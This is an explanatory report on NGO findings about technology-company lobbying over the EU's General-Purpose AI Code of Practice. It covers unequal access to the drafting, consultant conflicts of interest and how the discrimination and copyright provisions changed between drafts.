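# NGO reports on Big Tech lobbying over the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

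## What is the Code of Practice, and who investigated the lobbying over it?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which can do many different tasks and which other firms build into their own products. Thirteen independent experts began drafting the Code in autumn 2024, working with the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission. The Commission published the final text in July 2025.

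In April 2025, while the experts were still working on the final version, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO) and LobbyControl reported that large technology companies had better access to the drafting than other participants and had used it to weaken the text. In June the groups announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman about the consultants who supported the drafting. The Ombudsman investigates maladministration by EU institutions, but its findings are not binding.

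### The legal duties behind the Code

The AI Act places duties on model providers, the companies that develop general-purpose models and put them on the EU market. The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which gives the consolidated text of July 2026, sets out four general duties. A provider must keep technical documentation of its model, including how it trained and tested it, and give this to the authorities on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, in particular for respecting rights that authors and publishers have reserved. It must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

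Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, for instance to public health, public security or fundamental rights. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). *Article 55*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's unofficial online copy of the law, lists the further duties of these models' providers. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attacks to find its weaknesses. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

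Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks, but it doesn't list those risks or give any indication of how much testing is enough. Lawmakers left those matters largely to codes of practice. Under *Article 56*, as reproduced on the unofficial site artificialintelligenceact.eu, a code should cover the type and nature of the systemic risks and the procedures for assessing and managing them.

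Signing the Code gives a company an easier way to show that it complies with the AI Act. In its questions and answers on the Code, the European Commission says the document does not add to or extend the Act's obligations. If a company signs, the AI Office focuses on checking whether it follows the Code, which means less paperwork and more predictability for the company. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show that it meets them by other adequate means, which the Commission then assesses.

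Providers may rely on the Code until harmonised standards exist. These are technical standards that private European bodies write at the Commission's request. They carry more legal weight than the Code because a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law.

A weaker Code therefore reduces what a provider has to do before the Commission treats it as compliant, without changing the AI Act itself. That gives companies with frontier models on the European market a reason to lobby over it. The Act also gave providers a reason to want some code rather than none, because the Commission could have written common rules itself if the drafting had failed by August 2025.

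### How the drafting was supposed to work

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and Article 56 required codes of practice to be ready nine months later, by 2 May 2025. On 30 July 2024, the AI Office had invited applications to take part. It held an opening plenary online on 30 September with nearly 1,000 participants, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page of March 2025. Participants included model providers, firms that build on the models, industry associations, rightsholders, academics and civil society organisations. The Commission later counted over 1,400 participants and more than 1,600 written submissions for the whole process.

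The AI Office picked 13 chairs and vice-chairs ("the chairs") from the independent experts who had put themselves forward, to lead four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three each took one part of systemic risk: assessing it, reducing it by technical means, and governing it within a company. In each of three planned rounds, the chairs would present a draft, the working groups would discuss it online, participants would have about two weeks to comment in writing, and the chairs would revise the draft.

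The AI Office also invited model providers, as the main addressees of the Code, to dedicated workshops with the chairs in every round. This has some basis in Article 56, under which the AI Office may invite providers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society, academia and other stakeholders "may support the process". The groups' complaint about access concerns how the workshops operated in practice.

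The first two drafts came out on schedule, on 14 November and 19 December 2024. The European Commission reported 354 written submissions on the first draft and promised a third draft for the week of 17 February (*Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024). The third draft came out on 11 March 2025, with the final text still due in May (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) state in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, that the 2 May deadline passed without a Code.

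The final Code came out on 10 July 2025, the same day as the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). It has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers, while the safety and security chapter is for the few whose models carry systemic risk. On 1 August, the AI Office and the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, published their assessment that the Code was adequate. The duties the Code covers began to apply the next day.

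For the first year, the AI Office promised not to fault signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment. The Commission said it would enforce the duties with fines from 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Code was two months late, and the reason matters for the lobbying question because it bears on who controlled the text. Goethe University's *AI Regulation Made in Frankfurt*, an article about the law professor Alexander Peukert, who co-chaired the work on copyright, attributes the delay mainly to coordination between the drafters, the AI Office and other Commission departments. No draft appeared without first being coordinated with the Commission's hierarchy, which sometimes sent back detailed comments. The university is reporting on its own professor, so its account may well favour the drafters. Still, it means a change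 between drafts could have come from a company's request, the chairs' own judgement or inside the Commission, and the published drafts alone will not always show which.

### Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl

Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO) is a research and campaign group in Brussels that has worked on corporate lobbying of the EU institutions since 1997, in fields including agriculture, energy, trade, finance and technology. It is funded by individual donations and by grants from trusts and foundations, and its *Who we are* page states a policy of refusing money from corporations and EU institutions. LobbyControl is a registered non-profit in Cologne, founded in 2005, that covers lobbying in Germany and at European level, according to its *About Us* page. Its members fund most of its work. Its statement of income and spending, *Einnahmen-Ausgaben-Überschussrechnung* (2026),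 shows about €1.1 million in membership fees and €230,000 in grants for 2025.

Both groups openly advocate tighter limits on corporate influence, and in 2023 they ran a joint petition against the secrecy of EU law-making negotiations. Their advocacy is a reason to separate the documents they have uncovered from the conclusions they draw.

Some of their material is public data that few others add up. One source is the EU's transparency register, where lobbyists declare their spending. The Brussels Times' *Large companies spent over €380 million on EU lobbying in 2025* reports on a June 2026 study in which the two groups totalled the lobbying budgets of every company and sector organisation declaring at least €1 million a year, and found a 50% increase since 2020. Another source is meeting records, which show who met whom and how often, but usually little about what they said.

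Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO) uses freedom-of-information requests to find out what companies lobby for. These have produced minutes of Commission meetings and position papers that companies sent to the Swedish government. Members of the European Parliament are not subject to such requests, so there are fewer records of how companies lobby them. The groups also use leaked papers and interviews, and their investigation of the Code relied heavily on both. They drew on confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had submitted to member states, and on conversations with insiders, several of whom would speak only anonymously. The leaked papers are good evidence of what the companies wanted, but the anonymous interviews are harder to weigh because readers cannot judge what the speakers were in a position to know.

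### The reports of 2023

Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO) had followed this subject since before the Code existed. In February 2023, its *The lobbying ghost in the machine* used internal documents to argue that US technology companies had pushed EU lawmakers into postponing a decision on how to regulate general-purpose AI. *Byte by byte* followed in November, during the last negotiations over the AI Act, and covered "foundation models", large models that developers can adapt to many uses. CEO counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials in 2023, of which 84 were with industry and trade associations, twelve with civil society and one with academics. In the Parliament, industry accounted for 185 of 277 meetings, or about two thirds, up from 56% in 2019 to 2022. The papers from Sweden showed that Google and Microsoft had asked governments to drop the disclosure of copyrighted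 training material, and Meta had sent member states a 134-page table with its preferred wording next to that of the three EU institutions. CEO concluded that the companies had largely kept much-needed requirements for foundation models out of the law.

The figures are strong evidence that industry had far more access than anyone else, but weaker evidence that this access decided the result, because the companies had allies with their own motives. CEO itself reported that the French government, which hoped to build a national AI industry around the start-up Mistral, thought the proposed obligations were too strict.

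According to CEO, the final negotiations of December 2023 severely weakened most of the binding obligations and left important safeguards to a voluntary code. That is somewhat too bleak, since the duties in Articles 53 and 55 survived as binding law. But much of the practical detail was left to a code that nobody had written yet, so the group understandably kept watching.

### Lobbying and regulatory capture

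Accusations like these raise the question of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Lobbying is much broader and covers any attempt by an outside interest to influence a public decision. Critics of the technology companies lobbied too. The European Writers' Council, for example, complained privately to the responsible commissioner about the rushed drafting of the Code.

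Suppose an agency is setting a limit for a pesticide in drinking water. The manufacturer tells the agency that the proposed test gives false alarms, and the agency confirms this and chooses a better test. The manufacturer has lobbied successfully, and the public has lost nothing. It would be capture if the agency instead raised the limit because the manufacturer pressed for it, even though the agency's own scientists considered the higher level harmful.

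Proving that companies captured the Code therefore requires evidence that their lobbying moved the text in their direction and that the public is worse off as a result. Frequent meetings with the chairs and a text that moved the companies' way are not enough. Whether the public is worse off depends partly on what one thinks the Code should have protected. The effect of the lobbying is hard to establish because other forces were pushing the same way. As Marcelin and Apraxine describe, the Commission's priorities had shifted towards competitiveness and simpler rules by the time the drafting was under way. Officials who already wanted a lighter Code might have pushed for one without any company's help.

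### The publications of 2025

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO) published a report on industry influence over the harmonised standards for AI. It then investigated the Code jointly with LobbyControl. Their report, *Coded for Privileged Access*, appeared on 30 April, two days before the legal deadline and after participants had sent in their last comments. Euronews (2025) covered it the same day. On 4 June, five weeks before the final Code, the two groups announced a complaint to the Ombudsman, alleging that the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

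## Did technology companies get better access than everyone else?

The Commission's own documents show that model providers had better access to the drafting than other participants. They had a series of meetings with the chairs that other participants could not attend. The rest of what Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported in April 2025 concerns how hard everyone else found it to be heard. The groups based that part mostly on accounts from participants, some named and some anonymous.

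Model providers of any nationality had better access. The French company Mistral and the Finnish developer Silo AI took part in the workshops, while European companies that do not develop such models had to use the same meetings as campaigners and academics.

### The workshops for model providers

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) provided for the workshops before drafting began. The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out. According to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the chairs would lead the discussion with questions, some drawn from providers' responses to a recent public consultation. The Chatham House Rule applied, so people could use what they heard but not reveal who had said it.

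Everyone had a chance to influence the first draft by answering that consultation, which drew more than 430 responses, but only providers could also discuss it in a separate meeting with the people writing it. In such a meeting, a company can find out what worries a drafter, suggest different wording and hear straight away whether it might be acceptable. Providers had that opportunity repeatedly, and the European Commission's timetable of March 2025 lists a fourth set of provider workshops for the week of 24 March, after the third draft.

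The groups counted 15 US companies on the reported list of invitees, nearly half of the total, which implies a little over 30 invitations. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Amazon were on the list, as were OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. The count covers only invitations, so we can't infer from it who attended or who spoke most. The AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations for the drafting as a whole. By the groups' count, about 350 of them had no access to the workshops, including civil society organisations, academics and representatives of smaller European businesses.

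In its call for participants, the AI Office had promised to make up for this by sending minutes of the workshops to all plenary participants. It repeated the promise before the first workshop, specifying that the minutes would be "high-level". The groups' sources, whom the report does not name on this point, said participants never received them. If so, this was a more serious failing than holding the workshops, because other participants could not answer arguments they had not seen.

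Some minutes seem to exist. A researcher requested the drafting records in December 2025. After the European Commission listed the kinds of document it held, the researcher narrowed the request to a set that included minutes of five workshops. This does not show whether participants received the minutes at the time. For its later code on labelling AI-generated content, the Commission published the minutes of working group meetings and a list of participants online.

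### What other participants could do

Most organisations took part through large online meetings. They submitted questions beforehand through Slido, a web tool that lets an audience vote on questions, and the AI Office normally took the ten with the most votes. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a fundamental rights organisation, told the groups that the meetings had no chat function and that listeners could only react to speakers with emojis. According to the report, participants could not unmute themselves either. Anonymous sources said the AI Office sometimes sidestepped controversial questions.

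A vote is a reasonable way to choose questions in a meeting with hundreds of people, but it favours widely shared questions over specialised ones and leaves little room to follow up an unsatisfactory answer. Other participants could also apply for speaking slots, but the groups complained that the deadline for applying sometimes fell before the AI Office had sent out the document under discussion.

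Participants also had difficulty finding each other. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of individual participants and did not get one. She wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies. The council published *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) on the same day as the groups' report, repeating the criticism and calling the procedures flawed and favourable to the AI industry.

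The Commission's timetable partly supports the complaints about short deadlines. The second draft came out just before the Christmas holidays, and the working groups discussed it in the week of 13 January. The third draft came out about three weeks late, and the groups discussed it the following week. The AI Act's tight deadline explains some of this haste.

Companies had to work quickly too, but a large company can divide a long draft among several specialists. The groups said civil society organisations often had one or two people following everything. An anonymous source at an AI governance non-profit said the big technology firms had more policy staff than all the civil society organisations combined. The report gives no figures to check this against, though the general imbalance is easy to believe.

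Civil society organisations had long asked for a workshop of their own. They got one only after the third draft, and van der Geest said the organisers told them only minor changes were still possible. The European Commission's March timetable fits that account, since it lists provider workshops in January and March and none for civil society. The Commission later counted 40 workshops over the whole process, but it did not break the number down by who attended.

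Van der Geest and Pfister Fetz both represent organisations that wanted a stricter Code, so they had reason to stress what went wrong. But their descriptions of the format are fairly reliable, because hundreds of other people attended the same meetings and could have contradicted them about the chat function or the muted microphones. The claim that officials avoided controversial questions is weaker, because it comes from unnamed people and depends on what those people considered controversial.

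### Google's complaint and the Commission's denial

Google, by contrast, complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. By headcount it was right, since only a little over 30 of the nearly 400 organisations were providers. In a Slido vote, the companies could expect to lose to rightsholders or campaigners if those groups voted together.

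But the chairs wrote the text rather than putting it to a vote, and the providers had their own meetings with the chairs. The complaint would be stronger if the plenary had been the companies' only access to the drafting process.

The Commission did not reply to the groups before they published, but it responded to the press. Kroet's Euronews article *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that nobody had received any "structural favouring" and that all participants had "the same opportunity to engage in the process through ...".

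Regnier's claim about channels is wrong. Providers had a channel that the others lacked, and the Commission had announced it on its website six months earlier. Regnier may have meant that the plenary, the working groups and the written consultations were open to every approved participant, which is true, but the groups' complaint was about the additional meetings.

The AI Act offered a better defence. Article 56(3) allows providers to participate in the process, but civil society and other stakeholders only to support it. The law therefore gives providers a more central role, and it did not require the AI Office to include civil society at all. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the groups that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, in which civil society got a place that the Act did not guarantee and providers got direct access.

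There are also practical reasons for such an arrangement. Providers have to apply the Code, and they know things about their models that outsiders do not, such as how long a safety test takes or whether it gives consistent results. A drafter who never spoke to them could easily write a measure that nobody can carry out.

Article 56(3) permits but does not require the AI Office to invite providers. It does not provide for separate meetings between providers and the chairs, and it did not prevent the AI Office from sharing minutes or holding an early workshop for civil society. The Commission could fairly have argued that unequal access was lawful and useful. Instead, it denied that access was unequal, and so avoided explaining why it had not done more to offset the difference.

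### Who saw the final text first?

Two months later, on 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a more specific accusation in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. They wrote that the Commission had given a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Paul Nemitz had retired that year as a principal adviser at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati worked on European AI policy at The Future Society, a non-profit. They blamed the Commission's wish for signatures. They argued that officials had come to measure the Code's success by whether large companies signed it, so a company could get changes by threatening not to sign.

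Their article gives no source for the claim about exclusive access. Nemitz's career makes it plausible that he had heard something from inside the Commission, but readers cannot check this. Press reports from the preceding days support part of the claim. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers invited to key meeting on EU code of practice* that the Commission had invited companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to a meeting on 2 July, where it would show them the final version. Euronews had seen a document about a workshop the following week on the final Code and the benefits of signing it.

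These reports describe a planned preview for model providers about a week before publication. They do not show that only US firms were invited, or that any company had already seen the text when Nemitz and Oueslati wrote their article. Showing companies a finished text to persuade them to sign would be a courtesy that other participants might reasonably resent. If the text could still change, the preview would also have given companies a round of comments that nobody else had, but there is no public evidence of that beyond the article.

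### The consultants

The groups also objected to the outside firms that helped run the process. *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported in July that external consultants would manage the drafting. Later that month, the European AI Office described a smaller role, logistical support for the chairs. The Commission gave the work to a consortium of three organisations under a framework contract from 2022. The French consultancy Wavestone led the consortium, with the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, as partners.

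Wavestone, Intellera and CEPS all had ties to model providers. Wavestone announced in 2023 that Microsoft had selected it to help French companies adopt Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. It received a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024, when it was already working on the Code. It had also worked with Google's cloud business and was a partner of Amazon's. Accenture, which bought Intellera in April 2024, described itself in early 2025 as a key partner of Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia. CEPS counted Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members. Membership costs them between €15,000 and €30,000 a year and lets them join its policy task forces and comment on its research priorities.

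This is the best-documented part of the groups' case, since much of it comes from the firms' own publicity. It also casts doubt on an earlier press report that Wavestone had no general-purpose model providers among its clients. That could be literally true if French companies, rather than Microsoft, pay Wavestone to install Copilot. Either way, Wavestone had a commercial interest in Copilot's success. The link between CEPS and its members is looser, because a membership fee does not depend on how any product sells.

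How much these ties matter depends on what the consultants did. Unnamed insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that the consortium handled communications, dealt with stakeholders and collected questions for meetings, and that it would also review or summarise the written comments that went into the drafting. That last task is the sensitive one because the chairs could hardly read every submission closely, so whoever wrote the summaries could affect which points they noticed. The groups do not claim that the consultants wrote any of the Code, and they give no example of a summary that left out or distorted an argument.

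Wavestone would not tell the NGOs which tasks it had performed, citing "a right to privacy with regard to our customers", although the customer in this case was a public authority. It did not answer their questions about conflicts of interest, and Intellera and CEPS did not respond. In early June, the NGOs said the Commission had still not answered their follow-up questions, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

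The relevant law is the EU's Financial Regulation, which governs how the institutions award contracts. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Professional conflicting interests* gives the 2024 version's definition of that term. A firm has such an interest if its past or present work affects, or risks affecting, its capacity to perform the contract independently, impartially and objectively. A critic therefore does not have to prove that the firm did biased work. The framework contract also required the consultants to take all necessary measures to prevent conflicts, and the Commission had asked bidders to say whether they had any.

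Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa who has co-written a report on conflicts of interest for the European Parliament, was more cautious than the groups. He told them that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants and that ties to a company do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. He thought the ties in this case could compromise the firms' work, which might be politically problematic though "not illegal". He wanted to know whether the consortium had declared its ties, and whether the Commission had accepted them or checked for a conflict itself.

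### The complaint to the Ombudsman

The groups took a firmer line in the complaint they announced on 4 June 2025. They said the Commission should reject a contract if the consultancy has a vested commercial interest, Kroet reported. They argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct interest in the rules on general-purpose AI, because Wavestone worked with Microsoft and Intellera's owner sold generative AI services.

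Two earlier cases suggest how the Ombudsman might see this. In the first, the Commission paid the asset manager BlackRock to study how EU banking rules could take account of environmental and social risks. BlackRock bid €280,000 for a contract the Commission had valued at €550,000. Members of the European Parliament and a coalition of civil society organisations complained that BlackRock managed large investments that the new rules could affect.

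The European Ombudsman (2020) largely agreed with them. The Commission had argued that the study was technical and that BlackRock had little discretion in presenting its findings. The Ombudsman replied that even some discretion over how to summarise the findings created a risk, and that the Commission should have examined the company's interests much more thoroughly. But she found no maladministration, because the Financial Regulation was too vague to give staff clear grounds to exclude the company. She suggested that the Commission improve its guidance and consider changing the law.

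In the second case, the Commission hired a consultancy to study whether the Commission's merger rulings had correctly predicted how markets would develop. The consultancy had helped multinational companies prepare merger applications. The Commission at first defended the contract, saying it had taken steps to reduce the risk. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in June 2023, and the Commission ended the contract that August because people might see the study as biased. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission dealt with concerns about conflicts* (2023) closed the case without deciding whether the award had been wrong, on the grounds that further inquiries were no longer necessary.

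The BlackRock case is the closer parallel, because the consultants on the Code reportedly also summarised material for policymakers. Two differences favour the Commission. BlackRock was writing the study itself, whereas Wavestone and its partners supported independent experts who could read the original submissions. BlackRock also managed investments that the rules could affect directly, while the consultants would gain or lose only through their partners' business.

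However, the Commission can no longer rely so easily on vague rules. In August 2022, well before the consortium began work on the Code, it changed its internal procurement guidance to define professional conflicting interests, set out when to reject a bidder and let staff ask for more information. The law now also excludes bidders with professional conflicts of interest, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ethics standards in the EU administration*. But the new version of the Financial Regulation dates from September 2024 and may have come too late to govern this contract.

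As of December 2026, the Ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint. Demmke's questions about what the consortium declared, and what the Commission did to check it, still have no public answer.

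## Did the lobbying weaken the Code?

Lobbying probably helped weaken parts of the Code, but the public evidence does not show by how much. The third draft made several changes that Google and Microsoft had asked for. The final Code partly reversed some of these changes, and critics outside the industry had also objected to at least one of the original measures. The provider workshops alone are not enough to show whether lobbying weakened the Code.

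### Carpenter's test for capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a 2013 book he edited with David Moss, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter proposed a demanding test for claims of capture. Anyone who alleges capture must first state what the public interest requires, clearly enough that others can dispute it. They must then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry worked for the change and its efforts plausibly caused it. Carpenter thought people alleged capture too easily, often with no evidence beyond a decision that suited an industry.

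Changes to the Code's text are the easiest part to check because the chairs published each draft. The second draft is the natural one to compare later drafts against, since the companies were reacting to it, but it wasn't necessarily the version that best served the public interest. The chairs wrote it in five weeks and expected to change it. If they later weakened a provision, they may have been giving in to pressure or correcting a mistake.

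### What the companies objected to

Google's position is easy to document because lobbyists in Germany use a public register to file papers they send to the federal government and parliament. Google Germany's entry, Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), lists six papers on the Code, sent between October 2024 and February 2025. The longest, at 102 pages, went to the economics ministry on 15 January 2025, the day feedback on the second draft was due. On 17 February, about three weeks before the third draft, Google sent a two-page paper in English to the finance ministry and a one-page paper in German to members of parliament.

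In the English paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, Google argued that the drafts went far beyond the AI Act and included "ideas that were debated and rejected during the legislative process". It objected to compulsory risk assessments by outside parties, which it said could expose its intellectual property and create bottlenecks. It said that writing public reports every six months would keep essential staff from their work. It also said that publishing details of a model's size and training infrastructure could create security risks, and suggested ranges instead of exact figures. Google feared, too, that the copyright measures would apply outside the EU. The German paper, *AI Act Code of Practice*, makes much the same case to parliament and includes a warning about European competitiveness.

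Some of this was reasonable. The Code cannot add to the Act's obligations, and Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models without saying that outsiders must do it. But lawmakers deliberately left the detail to codes of practice, so a measure doesn't exceed the Act merely because the Act doesn't spell it out.

Meta made the same complaint in stronger terms, calling the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes.

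### Discrimination

The second draft listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the systemic risks that providers of the most capable models had to assess and reduce. Suppose hundreds of employers screen job applications with products built on one model, and the model marks down older applicants. The same fault would affect people across the labour market, and no single employer would see its full extent.

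The second draft also had an optional list of additional risks for providers to consider. In papers to member states, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for discrimination to be moved to that list. The third draft moved it there. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, a provider then had to check for discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

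The identical wording is good evidence that the two companies coordinated, directly or through a trade association that gave both the same text, but weaker evidence that they caused the change. The two short papers in the German register do not mention discrimination. But in the English one, Google asked for a list of risks that providers can reduce "at the model level", which could have had a similar effect because discrimination often depends on how a customer uses a model.

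There is a good case that the public interest required the stricter version. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on fundamental rights, such as the right to non-discrimination. A coalition of civil society groups protested in Center for Democracy & Technology's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025) that the third draft had made it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights, as well as risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. CAIDP, a policy group that took part in three of the four working groups, also criticised the draft for making it optional to assess discrimination.

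The best argument for the change comes from the same definition, Article 3(65), which requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Much simpler software can discriminate too, so a drafter could conclude that discrimination doesn't qualify. The two conditions that campaigners disliked in the third draft are both close to the Act's wording.

The Center for Democracy & Technology disputes that reading in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It cites Recital 110, an explanatory passage of the Act that mentions harmful bias and discrimination, and argues that the most capable models amplify existing risks through their unprecedented scale. This seems the better reading of the Act as a whole, since lawmakers would hardly have named fundamental rights in the definition if familiar harms to those rights could never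 count. But the chairs' reading was not absurd, and they could have reached it without being lobbied.

But the definition did not change between December and March, so it cannot by itself explain why the chairs moved discrimination off the mandatory list. The companies' legal arguments may have changed how the chairs read the definition. If the chairs found those arguments correct, the lobbying succeeded without capture. It would be capture if they still thought the risk belonged on the mandatory list and moved it to keep the companies' support. No public document shows which happened, or whether the change came from the Commission.

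The final Code is weaker on discrimination than the second draft and somewhat stronger than the third. Discrimination did not return to the mandatory list, but providers must consider risks to fundamental rights when they work out which other systemic risks their model poses, and the Code gives non-discrimination as an example. A provider therefore can't ignore discrimination, but it makes the first judgement about whether the risk is systemic.

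### Copyright

The lobbying was fiercest over copyright. The employers' federation BusinessEurope called it the "make or break" chapter in a paper to the Swedish government. A representative of an AI governance non-profit told the campaign groups that industry resisted the copyright chapter far more than it resisted external evaluation.

The clearest example concerns datasets that a developer gets from someone else. The developer may not know whether whoever compiled the data respected authors' rights. According to *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, an analysis by the London law firm Slaughter and May, signatories to the second draft would make reasonable efforts to assess this, including copyright due diligence before signing a contract for the data. For private datasets, they would also seek assurances from the supplier.

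The third draft required much less. Signatories only had to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers that gathered the data had obeyed robots.txt, a file in which website owners state what automated programs may copy. The final Code removed this requirement too.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl described the first step as a change from due diligence to "reasonable efforts". That is slightly misleading, because the second draft already contained the words "reasonable efforts", even though Google asked for them in February. The real concession reduced what a provider had to find out, because a question about web crawlers reveals little about pirated books that were not collected by crawling websites.

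Google and Microsoft argued that the earlier copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof. In a copyright case, the author normally has to prove that someone copied the work. The companies said the Code would instead make them "demonstrate proof of compliance" in advance, although the AI Act requires only a policy to comply with copyright law.

Their argument is only partly convincing. A duty to keep records for a regulator does not change who must prove what in court, and companies in many industries have to check their suppliers. Authors also struggle to meet the ordinary burden of proof because they usually cannot see what a model was trained on. Nina George of the European Writers' Council told the groups that, without a list of titles, authors could neither file complaints nor check whether companies had respected their opt-outs. But full due diligence could be close to impossible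 for a dataset with millions of items from unknown owners, particularly for a small developer.

That makes the public interest harder to define here than for discrimination. Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels, argues that licensing works with a few large publishers but not with millions of rightsholders. It expects licensing demands to bias training data, and to reduce competition because start-ups cannot afford the fees. Someone who accepts this might welcome a weaker copyright chapter. But Bruegel also notes that the Code is more lenient about data from third-party intermediaries. A developer could therefore avoid some of the Code's rules by having another firm collect the data, which is hard to defend on any view of copyright.

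Other copyright measures also changed in the companies' favour in March. In *AI copyright measures further diluted in EU code of practice*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the third draft made commitments proportionate to a provider's size and limited the ability to lodge complaints. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, noted that the draft no longer prescribed measures against overfitting, which can cause a model to reproduce its training material. Signatories now had to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output, using technical means of their choice.

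The chairs described these changes more mildly, writing in the copyright section of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the section "retains core elements of the first two drafts in a simplified and clearer form". That may be fair for the section's structure, but replacing due diligence with a question about crawlers was more than a simplification.

The last round of drafting partly strengthened the copyright chapter. Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code* counts many of the final changes as favourable to rightsholders, though not the deletion of the dataset measure. For example, the final text requires technical safeguards to prevent infringing output, whereas the third draft asked for reasonable efforts.

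The chair's explanation for deleting the dataset measure complicates the argument that industry captured the drafting process. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain and users' rights, recalls the chair telling the last plenary that the drafters might drop the measure because all categories of stakeholders had criticised it. But rightsholders may well have found the third draft's version too weak to be of much use, while companies wanted no such duty at all. If so, deleting the measure suited only the companies.

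### Who else wanted a lighter Code?

In February 2025, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". Her promise came a week after public criticism from Meta and Google, but it also fitted the Commission's new emphasis on competitiveness.

The Commission also wanted signatures, which gave companies the leverage that Nemitz and Oueslati described. A civil society representative told the campaign groups that the drafters did not want to give companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". This explains how lobbying could work more than it offers an alternative to the lobbying explanation.

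Spain and other national governments called for a comprehensive revision of the third draft, according to STM's *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. STM represents academic publishers, who thought that draft undermined existing copyright protections. Other governments may have pressed for lighter rules, as the companies were asking them to. Google sent its papers to three German ministries. If Germany repeated Google's arguments in Brussels, its intervention would look independent in the Commission's records even though the arguments came from Google.

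The US government's letter came too late to explain the third draft, which had been public for seven weeks when Bloomberg reported on the letter at the end of April 2025. The US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission, calling the Code excessively burdensome and pushing for a pause in implementing the AI Act. According to STM, the Mission acknowledged improvements but asked for more flexibility, less prescriptive rules and better protection of trade secrets. The letter could have affected the final Code, but that version was firmer than the third draft on discrimination and infringing output. Earlier American pressure, such as Vice President JD Vance's warning in Paris in February that EU regulation could "kill" the technology, might have had more influence on the changes in the third draft.

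The Commission's priorities and the companies' demands therefore coincided during the weeks when the chairs were writing the third draft. The companies' demands probably made a difference, because the Commission wanted a lighter Code but had not specified which burdens to remove, and the companies made specific requests. This is an inference from timing and content, and the chairs might have made some of the same cuts anyway.

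### What the final Code kept

The safety chapter still requires a lot of the companies it covers. They must always assess four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, help with cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. They must decide in advance what level of risk they would accept and assess the model against it before release. They must also bring in independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when they cannot find qualified ones. Google had argued that compulsory outside assessment was contrary to the AI Act, and it lost much of that argument.

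Industry's reaction was mixed. Bitkom is a German digital industry association whose members include Google. Its *EU stellt hohe Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter* (2025) welcomed a text that was simpler and closer to the law than the first drafts, but warned about difficult risk assessments and heavy bureaucracy.

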